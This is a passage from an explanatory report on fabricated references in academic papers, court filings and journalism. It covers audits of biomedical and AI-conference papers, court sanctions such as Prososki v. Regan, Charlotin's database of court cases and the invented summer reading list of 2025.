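Zhao and colleagues accept any work that at least three others have cited. This rule correctly spares real papers such as "AugMix", but it would also accept the education paper, which has 43 citations. The problem seems to be growing. In their data, references that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them have become much more common since 2024 in all four archives.

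According to Tay, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex do not appear to create entries for references they cannot match, which makes them safer for confirming that a work exists. But if their matching is too loose, they may attach an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title, and a reader who follows the link will find a real article that the citing author may never have seen.

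## Fabricated references in academic publishing

Apart from the large audits, people mostly discover false references in published papers when they try to read the cited work. In April 2025, the *Journal of Academic Ethics* published an article on whistleblowing in Ethiopian public education. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site on retractions and research misconduct, reported that Erja Moore, an independent researcher in Finland, looked for some of the works cited in the article and found that they did not exist.

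A colleague asked Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, for help with two references from a paper on mental health after bowel surgery. The references were to recent articles, which she can usually find easily, but the journal issues they named contained different articles. Retraction Watch reported that 12 of the paper's 14 references did not exist.

Sometimes the person credited with a fabricated reference is the first to discover it, as Cabanac was. In November 2025 a paper in the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* cited an article that Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, had never written. The paper criticised websites where readers comment on published research as open to "misuse", and its last author was the journal's editor-in-chief, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025).

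Editors also stop some of these papers before publication. Robert Davison, who edits the *Information Systems Journal*, said in The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025) that he knows many of the authors in his field and can quickly spot a fake citation. Some of the fake citations named him as the author. Johnston, a lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Nature that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references. She looks for them with plagiarism software, which shows which references only partly match published bibliographies.

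Discoveries like these depend on a reader who knows the field or needs the article, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

### The audit in *The Lancet*

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who also led the test of 26 models on biomedical references, published an audit with colleagues as a research letter in *The Lancet*. They examined 2.5 million papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026.

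*Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, describes how researchers identified fabricated references. Their program looked up each reference's identifier in PubMed and Crossref, a registry of DOIs, and compared the record with the details in the citing paper. Filters removed harmless differences, such as shortened titles. The program then searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The researchers counted a reference as fabricated if none of the four listed the work. If the work existed but the identifier belonged to something else, they recorded an ordinary reference error.

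The program checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones, spread over 2,810 papers. In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 contained any. By 2025 it was one in 458, and in the weeks up to 18 February 2026 one in 277. The widely reported twelvefold increase is in fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. The rate was 56.9 in early 2026.

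Topaz and colleagues put the precision of their system at 91%. If that applies to the final count, about 360 of the 4,046 references are probably not fabrications. They did not measure how many fabrications the system missed, according to Practical Neurology, but the design suggests that it missed a great many. The system checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives to each article it lists, and left out the other 23% (HealthDay, 2026). A work that does not exist has no such number, so the audit could include a fabricated reference only if it carried another article's number or an invalid one.

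This probably explains much of the gap between the audit and the estimate by Zhao and colleagues. With an average of 39 verified references per paper, the *Lancet* rate for the end of 2025 was about one fabricated reference in 7,700. Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.27%, or about one in 370, for PubMed Central in August 2025. The *Lancet* counts are best read as a minimum, and their steep rise is more informative than their level.

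#### Timing and possible causes

Topaz and colleagues could not determine from the audit why the references were false. They named paper mills (businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI tools as possible causes, and did not rule out changes in how journals are indexed. Their main argument for AI is that the rate was flat through 2023 and began to climb in mid-2024, after ChatGPT's release. They attribute the delay after the release to the 100 to 200 days papers typically spend between submission and publication.

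That lag accounts for only part of the delay. A paper written with ChatGPT in early 2023 would normally have appeared by the end of that year. Zhao and colleagues saw the same late start in an audit that covered mostly preprints, which appear within days.

Some of the papers look like the work of paper mills. Eleven papers published in one surgical journal in 2025 shared the same two core authors and had 15 fabricated references, on subjects as far apart as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. Most cases are less suspicious. Of the 2,810 affected papers, 2,564 had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz told ThePrint (*1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation*, 2026) that many of these are "likely honest mistakes" by authors who did not check what a tool had given them.

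#### Review articles and publishers' responses

Review articles, which summarise the research on a question, had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers (16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000). This may be partly because reviews usually cite more works and so have more chances to include a false one. The higher rate matters because doctors and the committees that write clinical guidelines rely on reviews. The worst example that Topaz and colleagues described was a 2025 paper in a cancer journal on a technique for reconnecting the urinary tract, in which 18 of the 30 references they could verify were fabricated. Each one fitted the narrow surgical topic, named real urologists as authors and was dated 2023 or 2024. Other papers have already cited some of these invented works, and some appear in systematic reviews that inform patient care, according to the University of Eastern Finland's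 *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*.

At the time of the audit, publishers had acted on about 45 of the affected papers and had taken no action on the other 98.4%. Many of the papers were only months old, and in most cases probably nobody had yet looked up the references, so the lack of action does not necessarily mean that publishers had ignored complaints.

### Audits of computing conferences

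The main computing conferences peer-review papers much as journals do, and most of their papers are freely available, so they are easy to audit. Sakai and colleagues applied their title matching and hand check to all 17,842 papers from six meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the leading conferences on language technology. They checked only references to conference papers and arXiv preprints. They counted a reference as false if they couldn't find the work, or if at least two main details, such as the authors and the venue, differed from those of the closest real work.

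Sakai and colleagues found 295 affected papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. EMNLP 2025, the latest of the six conferences, had 154 of them. About half of the affected papers at the other two conferences that year came from workshops, which are usually less selective, whereas 105 of the 154 at EMNLP were in the main conference or its companion volume. Several research areas with high proportions of affected papers, including AI agents and the efficiency of language models, were new to EMNLP that year, and Sakai and colleagues suggest that organisers may have struggled to find qualified reviewers for them. The total is a minimum because they did not check references to most journals or to conferences in other fields.

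#### NeurIPS 2025

In January 2026 the detection company GPTZero published the list of 100 false references that Ansari later classified. For *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, and a person checked each reference on the list. At least three reviewers had read each paper, but the false references remained.

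The audit gives the number of affected papers as 51 in its text and 53 in the heading above its list. The magazine Fortune repeated the figure of 53. The 100 references on the list come from 51 papers, so 53 may be a mistake or left over from an earlier count. Either number is about 1.1% of the papers scanned. This is a minimum, because the company reported finding "hundreds" of false references but listed only 100.

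The manual check matters because GPTZero's checker wrongly flagged many real references in the test by Shi and colleagues. The list gives the reason for each verdict, so anyone can repeat the search. GPTZero's definition of a false reference is fairly broad. It excludes spelling mistakes and dead links but includes references to real papers with authors added or missing, so some entries are corrupted rather than invented.

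#### ICLR 2026

A month earlier GPTZero had checked papers still under review for ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. Esau, Shmatko and colleagues reported in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* that 50 of the 300 submissions they scanned contained at least one clearly fabricated reference. Three to five reviewers had already assessed each of the 50, and most had missed the false references. Two of these papers averaged 8 out of 10, which would almost certainly have meant acceptance. However, only five averaged 5 or more, so reviewers had marked down most for other reasons.

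The conference organisers then checked all submissions themselves, as ICLR described in a retrospective. A program extracted the references and compared them with several databases and web search results. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee groups of papers, therefore examined the flagged references, and the programme chairs then checked them all again. At least three people looked at each paper before the organisers rejected it, and authors could appeal.

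ICLR did not publish the number of papers it rejected for false references. It rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions (4.0%) without full review for breaking rules of any kind. Even if false references had been the reason every time, the share would be far below GPTZero's one in six. Authors withdrew another 5,042 submissions, some perhaps because of their references. GPTZero's sample of 300 may also have been unrepresentative, and the organisers may have been more lenient than GPTZero about references that listed the wrong authors for real papers.

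| Papers checked | Number | Share with at least one false reference |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central, 2023 | part of 2.5 million | 0.04% |
| PubMed Central, 2025 | part of 2.5 million | 0.22% |
| PubMed Central, early 2026 | part of 2.5 million | 0.36% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 7,236 | 0.28% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | 10,606 | 2.59% |
| NeurIPS 2025, accepted papers | 4,841 | about 1.1% |
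| ICLR 2026, papers under review | 300 | 16.7% |

The higher rates in computing do not prove that computer scientists are more careless than medical researchers, because the studies counted differently. The *Lancet* audit excluded most of the references likely to be false, while Sakai and colleagues and GPTZero also counted badly corrupted references to real works. Only the year-to-year rise supports a firm comparison, because Topaz's and Sakai's teams each used the same method throughout.

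### Whether a false reference invalidates the paper

The NeurIPS board replied to the audit in a statement to Fortune, printed in full in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026). The board pointed out that it had told reviewers in 2025 to flag such references. It also argued that, even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked only for a BibTeX entry.

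GPTZero's own list provides some support for this. One paper on automated scientific discovery cited "Mineclip", which does not exist. Its authors acknowledged a mistake in generating the reference and supplied the one they had meant, "Mine your own view", a real paper with the same first author. Another entry combines the title of one real paper with the authors, year and conference of a different one. Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment with BibTeX entries showed that such mistakes happen easily.

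The explanation fits other entries less well. One paper accounts for 13 of the 100, and GPTZero could not find a work with the same title and authors for any of the 13. An author who had read 13 real papers and needed only the formatting would be unlikely to get that result. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, also told Goldman that around half of the affected papers were probably machine-written or showed heavy AI use. That estimate comes from the company's own style detector, and in the other half a model may have supplied little beyond the references.

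Sakai and colleagues largely agree with the board. They argue that conferences accepted these papers for their substantive contributions and that authors should not face penalties after the fact. They also found that a false reference may not come from the author's own use of AI. One paper cited "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly presented at ACL 2024. No such work exists, but it has an entry in Google Scholar, which the author could have copied. Even so, the author had evidently not opened the cited work.

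How much a false reference matters depends on its role in the paper. If an experimental paper cites an invented work for background, its measurements may still be sound. In a review article, the cited works are the evidence, so a conclusion that rests on invented ones loses its support. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* makes a similar argument. Citations are not ordinarily data, so an invented one does not at first seem to meet the usual definition of fabrication, but in some papers citations function as data. On this view, the elevated rate in medical reviews is more worrying than the NeurIPS cases, although the rate at NeurIPS was higher.

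### From exposure to outcome

"Forty years of fertility transition in Hong Kong" appeared on 17 October 2025 in *China Population and Development Studies*, a Springer Nature journal. The publisher first defended the paper on the same grounds as the NeurIPS board, then retracted it. The lead author was a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong, and the corresponding author was her supervisor Paul Yip, an associate dean there and a member of the journal's editorial board.

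In early November a social media user wrote that, according to a friend, many of the references looked like AI hallucinations. Reporters found that at least 20 of the 61 appeared not to exist. The first on the list was an article supposedly published in the *Journal of Marriage and Family* in 2000, and several others had identifiers or links that led nowhere. One reference, "The Effects of Delayed Marriage on Fertility in Hong Kong", listed Yip himself as an author, but reporters could not find it in the issue of the *Journal of Family Issues* that the reference named, according to The Standard's *Non existent AI generated references trigger HKU PhD paper investigation*.

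Yip apologised within days. He said the student had used AI to help with the references and had not verified them, and that he had learned of this only after the allegations. He denied that this breached academic integrity, saying the content was not invented. The paper did not declare any AI use, although The Star reported that Springer Nature requires a declaration for anything beyond basic copy editing.

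On 10 November the publisher said in a notice that the references contained "mismatches and inaccuracies" and that the conclusions, data and theoretical framework were unaffected. Four days later the journal added a note that it was investigating, according to The Standard's *HKU PhD students paper under investigation over suspected AI generated references*. It retracted the paper on 15 December, at Yip's request. In the retraction note the publisher acknowledged that the editorial office had overlooked checking the references, as Ngo (2025) reported in *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found*.

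The university announced on 17 December that some of the cited publications did not exist, that AI had generated them and that the student had not disclosed this. Yip stepped down as associate dean and left the research committees of the faculty and the university, and the student faced disciplinary proceedings, according to RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025). The AI use was admitted and then confirmed by an investigation, which is unusually strong evidence, but nobody established that a model had written the paper's text.

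#### Cases where AI use is only inferred

In May 2026 the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial by its two editors and its deputy editor on attacks on academic freedom. At least nine of its 31 references named articles that did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*. Some credited real scholars with articles they had not written. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the three editors to help verify the references and retracted the editorial on 12 November because their answers did not resolve the problem. Retraction Watch noted that fake references can be a sign of AI use, and in this case they are the main evidence of it.

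Dove Medical Press retracted Tang and Zhao's *Research Progress and Clinical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of AI in the care of older pregnant women. Someone outside the journal had questioned one reference. The publisher checked the rest, found more problems and asked for an explanation, which the author could not provide. In the retraction notice, the editor and publisher wrote only that they no longer had confidence in the content, and did not mention AI use by the authors.

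The bowel surgery paper shows why a corrected reference list may not restore that confidence. After Waite's discovery, Retraction Watch received two replacement lists. The first contained more works that did not exist, and only the second consisted of real ones. An author who had worked from real articles and garbled the details should have been able to supply the correct references at once. Springer Nature said it would investigate.

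The editor-in-chief of the Polish journal *Biology of Sport* denied using AI after readers questioned references in two of his recent articles. He was an author of nine of the 120 papers in its latest issue. The journal will correct the articles instead of retracting them, and he has promised to replace the fake references, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references*. His denial does not explain where the nonexistent works came from, but outsiders cannot directly disprove it without a chat history or an admission.

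## Fabricated cases in court filings

Court cases are among the best-documented examples of fabricated references because a judge can order a lawyer to explain, under threat of a penalty, and usually publishes the explanation. A journal editor who doubts a reference can ask the author about it but cannot compel an answer. There are also very many such court cases, partly because someone in a lawsuit usually has a reason to check the references.

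### How false citations come to light

Lawyers gain directly from finding a false citation in an opponent's filing. The argument that rests on it loses support, and the court may strike the whole document or make the opponent pay for the wasted time. In the Ohio criminal case behind *2026 Ohio 965* (2026), defence counsel applied on 19 May 2025 to reopen proceedings, quoting statements attributed to the prosecution. Four days later the prosecution replied that the quotations were not in the record and asked for sanctions.

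Opponents sometimes also find out where a false citation came from. In *Garner v. Kadince*, a Utah appeal, they showed that a decision called "Royer v. Nelson" existed only in ChatGPT's output, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such incidents. A law clerk had got the citation from the chatbot, and the lawyers had filed the petition without reading it.

Legal citations are easier to check than scholarly ones. An American citation normally gives a volume number, the abbreviated name of a reporter (a published series of decisions) and a page, which together identify one location. When a lawyer in Hawaii cited "Greenspan v. Greenspan" with the numbers of two reporters, the court looked up both and found unrelated cases. The commercial services Westlaw and LexisNexis hold nearly all published American decisions in full, so a failed search there is much stronger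 evidence that a source does not exist than a failed search in Google Scholar. The main gap is in trial court orders, many of which are never published. Full text also lets a checker search for a quotation and find that no court wrote it.

Judges and their clerks also look cases up, since they have to decide whether the cases support the argument. Occasionally a judge suspects a fabrication before looking anything up. In the Israeli case *Vechtel v. Gershoni*, the judge came across a quotation attributed to one of her own judgments that she had never written. A Mississippi federal court grew suspicious because the invented decisions fitted the plaintiff's argument much better than her other citations did. *Justices ask lawyer about 'significant errors' in AI filing* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the justices of West Virginia's highest court questioned a lawyer about "fabricated"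 syllabus points. The court writes these numbered statements of law for its own decisions, so the justices were well placed to notice. Georgia's Supreme Court also raised false citations with a prosecutor during oral argument in a murder appeal, and later suspended her from practising before it for six months, according to the ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*.

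In *Victoria Place Flats v Assethold*, an English property tribunal judge tested Microsoft's Copilot and got fabricated Court of Appeal citations for one of the cases at issue. The tribunal concluded that a party's representative had relied on AI research without checking it properly, according to Charlotin.

Courts can order lawyers to explain a false citation, which often settles its origin. In *Versant Funding v. Teras*, a Florida case, the lawyers first withdrew a false citation without saying where it came from. They disclosed that an AI tool had produced it only when the court ordered them to explain.

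Software could take over some of this work, but it is not yet accurate enough to do so alone. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested AI checkers on 1,300 excerpts, most of them from genuine briefs into which the researchers had inserted errors. GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of the false citations. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, was only 55.0%, which implies that about six in ten flags were wrong. It was reliable on nonexistent cases but much weaker on wrong page numbers.

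These safeguards weaken when the opponent has no lawyer. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, a federal case in Connecticut, a lawyer cited three invented decisions against someone who was representing themselves, and the court had to investigate the citations itself. Charlotin records that the judge noted the lawyer faced nobody who could have alerted the court, and imposed a $500 penalty. Liu and colleagues point out that people without lawyers have no access to the commercial databases and often do not know that chatbots invent cases. Free collections such as CourtListener help only if the person already suspects something. Nobody knows how many false citations go unnoticed in such cases.

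### *Prososki v. Regan*

In a Nebraska divorce appeal, an opponent's check of a brief led a lawyer to admit using AI after he had repeatedly denied it, according to the Nebraska Supreme Court's decision in *Prososki v. Regan* (20 March 2026). The lawyer, Greg Lake of Omaha, had filed the brief on 31 July 2025 for the husband, who disputed the trial court's rulings on property and parenting time.

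On 26 August the wife's lawyer asked the court to strike the brief and dismiss the appeal. The lawyer alleged that the brief contained invented citations and quotations and misstated what courts had decided in real cases. The motion included a chart of examples.

Lake did not respond to the motion but asked to file a corrected brief, conceding that the citations were "sloppy" because he had copied and pasted from Westlaw without checking the official reporter. He denied inventing cases, relying on AI or trying to mislead anyone. He also said that the court had granted him extra time only on the day the brief was due, and that on the same day, while he was travelling, his computer had suffered a "catastrophic screen crack" that left him without it for five days.

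The court refused the request and heard the parties in February 2026. Lake now said that he had filed the wrong draft and had tried to submit the right one the next day. The court had no record of that attempt, only a replacement brief from that day in which Lake had added a missing section and changed nothing else. When the judges asked whether he had used AI, he answered "No, I did not", according to Vaquill's *Nebraska AI License Suspension* (2026), which draws on reports by the Omaha television station WOWT. (Vaquill sells access to a database of American law.) He conceded only under further questioning that the authorities he had cited were not properly grounded in Nebraska law.

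The judges had meanwhile checked the brief themselves and drew up a chart of 20 faulty authorities:

| What the court found | Number |
|---|---|
| Case does not exist as cited | 4 |
| Incorrect citation, usually with an invented quotation or an unsupported point | 6 |
| Real case, but with invented quotations or a holding it does not contain | 7 |
| Real statute or court rule with an invented quotation | 3 |

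Invented quotations appear in all four groups and affect 14 of the 20 authorities. Someone glancing at the list might have missed the problem with "Kennedy v. Kennedy", which Lake cited five times, because a Nebraska appeals court did decide a case of that name in 2019. The real case has a different citation and does not discuss parenting time. The passage Lake quoted appears nowhere in the state's case law.

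This chart also undermined his explanation. The court reasoned that careless copying from Westlaw could explain a few citations with slightly wrong numbers, but not nonexistent cases or quotations that appear in no case. It said that the story about the wrong draft "lacks credibility" and that a simple search, including one in the court's free online library, would have exposed the errors.

The judges did not decide whether Lake had used AI. They described the cases as "potentially AI-generated" and held that a lawyer's duties are the same either way. They struck the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred Lake to the Counsel for Discipline, the office that investigates Nebraska lawyers. In fairness to the husband, they also checked the trial record for plain error and found none. Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026),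 published the same day, went beyond the ruling by calling the filings AI-authored.

On 9 April News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use in state Supreme Court* (2026) still reported Lake's denial. It also gave the opposing lawyer's count of 57 errors in 63 citations, which is higher than the court's partly because Lake cited some authorities several times. A few days later, in an affidavit opposing a temporary suspension, Lake admitted for the first time that he had used AI to write the brief and called his lack of candour a "grave error of judgment". WOWT reported on 15 April that the chief justice had suspended him until further notice, pending a full investigation and a hearing. Vaquill did not find the suspension order itself, so the account of the suspension rests on news reports.

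Without the affidavit, the case would have rested on suspicion, as happened in the Nebraska court in *State v. Smith* in December 2026. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), a lawyer in that case could not explain two fictitious citations but denied that AI had written the passage, and the judges left the origin open.

### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has collected such cases from courts around the world in *AI Hallucination Cases*. According to its opening note, it includes decisions in which a court or tribunal has found or implied that someone relied on material invented by generative AI. The court must discuss AI use in more than a passing remark. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, though Charlotin includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to cover all fake citations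 or all uses of AI in court.

Under these rules, many entries in the database concern people without lawyers, and in many the court only suspected AI. A large number end in a warning rather than a punishment. The programmer Willison (2025) described the database more narrowly, as a list of cases in which a decision confirms that a lawyer presented invented material.

*Mata v. Avianca* is the best-known case but not the earliest. Eight days before Judge Castel ruled in *Mata*, a Maine court ruled on a self-represented litigant's filing that contained several fake citations (eDiscovery Today, 2025). In May 2023, an Australian appeal court dealt with fictitious authorities in an appeal by a man who may have had help from ChatGPT.

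The database held 116 cases in late May 2025, 149 about two weeks later, and 1,455 by 17 May 2026. Vaquill (2026) counted the entries in Charlotin's data file and found 2,184 by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 came from the United States. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gives a similar total of 2,203 for a public tracker in the same month, with 1,264 of those matters dating from 2026. Vaquill also counted 225 American entries involving lawyers up to the end of 2025, close to the 239 that a federal appeals court reported after consulting the database in February 2026.

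Between May and October 2026, Charlotin added about five cases a day. Some of that rise may reflect more thorough collection, since other lawyers and researchers send him decisions, and judges have also become more alert. But false citations seem to be getting more common in filings, despite better models. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT's default model the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% were false for GPT-3.5 and 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but the rate rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and the cases are less famous, so they take longer to check.

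#### Lawyers and people representing themselves

People representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries and lawyers for 587, with one case in both groups. The remaining 20 or so involve others, such as judges and expert witnesses. The proportions have changed little since October 2025, when Pfefferkorn's *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* found 160 self-represented cases and 117 involving lawyers or their staff in the same database.

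These figures do not show which group is more careless, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI. People without lawyers have more reason to rely on a free chatbot and fewer means of checking its output, but they often face trained opponents who do check. Errors by lawyers whose opponents are unrepresented are the most likely to be missing from the database.

Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, also examined 114 of the lawyer cases by reading the court orders and looking up the firms. Half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices, and another 39.5% had between two and 25 lawyers. Most American law firms are small, which partly explains these figures. Pfefferkorn suggests that solo and small-firm lawyers also have less support and time. Schwartz, the lawyer who used ChatGPT in *Mata*, fits this description.

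#### What "Implied" means

The database has a field for the AI tool. In the American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found the following:

| Tool field | Entries | What the entries usually describe |
|---|---|---|
| "Implied" | 321 | The court inferred or suspected AI use, often from the false citations alone |
| "Unidentified" | 145 | Someone admitted using AI, or the court found that they had, but nobody named the tool |
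| A named tool | 117 | The lawyer or the court identified it, most often as ChatGPT |

Charlotin's introductory note does not define "Implied", so the third column describes how he uses the labels. For example, he uses "Implied" for *Beenshoof v. Chin*, where the court could not find a cited case in any major database and referred to an earlier AI incident, but nobody admitted anything. He uses "Unidentified" for *Ramirez v. Humala*, where a paralegal had used unspecified "AI-based research assistants".

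The line between the two labels is not strict. An Israeli judge wrote that they could not see how anything but AI could produce a citation to an imaginary judgment, and Charlotin entered the tool as "Unidentified", although the judge was also inferring AI use. Some "Implied" entries have strong evidence behind them. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court dismissed a petition that cited false precedents and had "Criado com MobiOffice" ("Created with MobiOffice") on its pages, after confirming that MobiOffice has a built-in AI writing assistant. By contrast, *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual* was still labeled "Implied" after the court had accepted an audit pointing to human error.

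Vaquill concludes from the tool field that in most cases nobody knows which tool the lawyer used. For the "Implied" entries, which make up 55% of the American cases involving lawyers, often nobody has established that the lawyer used one at all. The database is therefore good evidence that courts are finding many more false citations, but it is not a list of proven AI use.

### Large firms and specialist tools

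Money and specialist software reduce the risk but do not remove it. In *United States v. Farris*, decided by a federal appeals court on 3 April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product from Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters. The court warned that the danger remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Of the 117 American lawyer entries that name a tool, Vaquill roughly counts 30 to 40 involving a product sold to lawyers and about 57 involving ChatGPT or another GPT model. Lawyers may use general chatbots more, so these numbers do not show which kind of tool is safer.

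Magesh and colleagues found that even specialist tools that search real cases can misrepresent them. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 court matters in the tracker involved the same fault, a real authority cited for something it does not say.

Demir's own experiment suggests a reason. He gave six language models passages from court opinions with the description of a cited case's holding removed, and asked them to choose the right holding from a list or answer that none applied. When the list left out the right holding, the models still chose a wrong one 38% to 86% of the time. A lawyer who asks a model for a case supporting an argument may get the closest match even when no case supports it.

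False citations have also appeared in filings by prominent law firms, as recently as April 2026 (*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, 2026). That month Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's best-known firms, apologised for errors like those in the Nebraska brief, according to *57 of 63*, a promotional article about Lake's suspension. The article is not a careful source, since it states that about 20 of Lake's citations were to cases that never existed, while the court counted only four.

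### False evidence and filings outside the United States

Some invented references in court filings are to the record rather than to cases. In *Huffman Construction*, a construction dispute before a federal contracts board, more than 70% of the citations in one brief were inaccurate, including some to the hearing transcript and the evidence file. Counsel admitted that AI had generated parts of the brief, and the board struck it. These errors are harder for outsiders to find because the transcript is not in any public database, but the opponent has a copy.

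Expert witnesses have also submitted false references. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a case against the developer of the chatbot Claude, an expert's statement cited a real article with a false title and false authors that Claude had produced. The court struck part of the statement and considered the error when judging the expert's credibility.

In the English case *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority*, a former solicitor challenged a disciplinary decision and cited at least 27 cases that the regulator could not find. He denied using AI and said he had found the cases through Google searches, but admitted he had never read them. In May 2025 the High Court found his explanations unreliable, threw out the appeal and ordered him to pay £24,727 in costs. Charlotin lists the tool as "Google Search (Allegedly)". Google now places AI-written summaries above many search results, so someone could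 pick up an invented case without opening a chatbot, but nobody established that this had happened to Bandla.

A few weeks later, in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, the President of the King's Bench Division, one of England's most senior judges, dealt with fake authorities that lawyers had put before the courts. Hausfeld's *AI for Legal Professionals* quotes her warning that the "coherent and plausible responses" of AI tools "may turn out to be entirely incorrect".

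### False citations in rulings

Judges have also issued rulings with false citations. Demir notes that their orders are among the documented cases, and the database has a category for them. In November 2025 Colombia's Supreme Court of Justice quashed a judge's order that contained two false quotations from earlier decisions. Charlotin lists the AI tool as "Implied". In the same month he added *Osman Medical Centre v. Santé Québec*, in which an arbitrator's award relied on a fabricated case and one side was asking a court to set the award aside.

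False citations are harder to catch in a judgment than in a party's filing. Nobody files a reply to a judgment, and the losing party may not think to look up the judge's authorities or may have no money left for an appeal. Courts can also copy a false citation from one side's filing without using AI themselves, which Pfefferkorn warns against. This is more likely when the other side has no lawyer to challenge the citation.

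A ruling that exposes a false citation also puts it on record. Legal publishers reproduce the judge's text, so a search for the invented case may lead to a real decision that mentions it. The published version of *Montgomery v. AFL-CIO*, a Tennessee ruling from November 2025, includes an editor's note that some of the citations discussed are incorrect or do not exist. The publisher kept them as part of the official record but removed the links.

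## Invented sources in journalism, consultancy and government reports

Newspaper articles rarely have reference lists. Reporters instead name their sources in the text, such as the people they interviewed, the books they recommend and the places they visited. When a language model invents one of these, there is no volume number or DOI to look up, and no program can screen a whole archive for it. Somebody has to search for the book or contact the person quoted. The person who does so is usually a reader who knows the subject, a rival reporter, or someone who finds a quotation falsely attributed to them.

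Nobody indexes these cases the way Charlotin indexes court cases. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a running list of the main ones for Press Gazette, a British trade publication, and asks readers to send in any she has missed. The list mixes invented sources with stolen identities, doctored pictures and columns that real people wrote with a chatbot. It shows what kinds of case occur, but not how often.

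### The summer reading list of 2025

In mid-May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* distributed a summer supplement called "Heat Index". One page recommended 15 books, of which only five exist, according to *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025), a story by the American broadcaster NPR published by WBHM. The list attributed the others to well-known novelists and gave them plots that suited those writers. It described "Tidewater Dreams" as Isabel Allende's first novel about climate change, and credited Andy Weir, who wrote *The Martian*, with a thriller about a conscious AI system.

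The real books that NPR named, by Ray Bradbury, Françoise Sagan and Jess Walter, were all more than ten years old. Summer guides tend to feature new books, which models cite least accurately.

Readers noticed the problem. According to the technology news site Futurism, a book podcaster known as Tina Books posted an image of the page on Instagram, and the novelist Rachael King shared it on Bluesky. Min Jin Lee, the supposed author of "Nightshade Market", said she had not written the novel and never would, the Associated Press reported in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025).

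The list had no byline, but the freelance writer Marco Buscaglia soon took responsibility. He admitted in 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* that he had generated part of the guide with AI. He said he sometimes used AI for background and always checked the material, but had not checked it this time.

Buscaglia made the supplement for King Features, a unit of the publisher Hearst that sells comics and columns to newspapers. King Features said he had not disclosed his use of AI, which its policy forbade, and stopped working with him. Nobody at the *Sun-Times* had read the section before it went out. Victor Lim, an executive at the newspaper's owner, said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that the company had assumed a newspaper publisher would edit its own supplements. Both newspapers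 removed the supplement from their digital editions, and the *Sun-Times* did not charge subscribers for the edition, according to PRNEWS's *News Outlets Respond to AI-Generated Summer Reading List Insert*.

The A.V. Club's *The Chicago Sun-Times, Philadelphia Inquirer fall victim to AI slop* reports that other pages of the supplement quoted experts who do not exist. Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told 404 Media that even after the withdrawal, library users kept asking him for the nonexistent books over the summer.

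### The "Margaux Blanchard" articles

In August 2025 Jacob Furedi, the editor of the long-form magazine Dispatch, received a pitch from a freelance journalist calling herself Margaux Blanchard. She offered a report from Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado that had supposedly become a secret training ground for death investigators. Furedi could find nothing about the town. Blanchard replied that Gravemont "doesn't advertise itself" and that she had made public records requests, but ignored his request to see them. The town does not exist. Furedi alerted Press Gazette.

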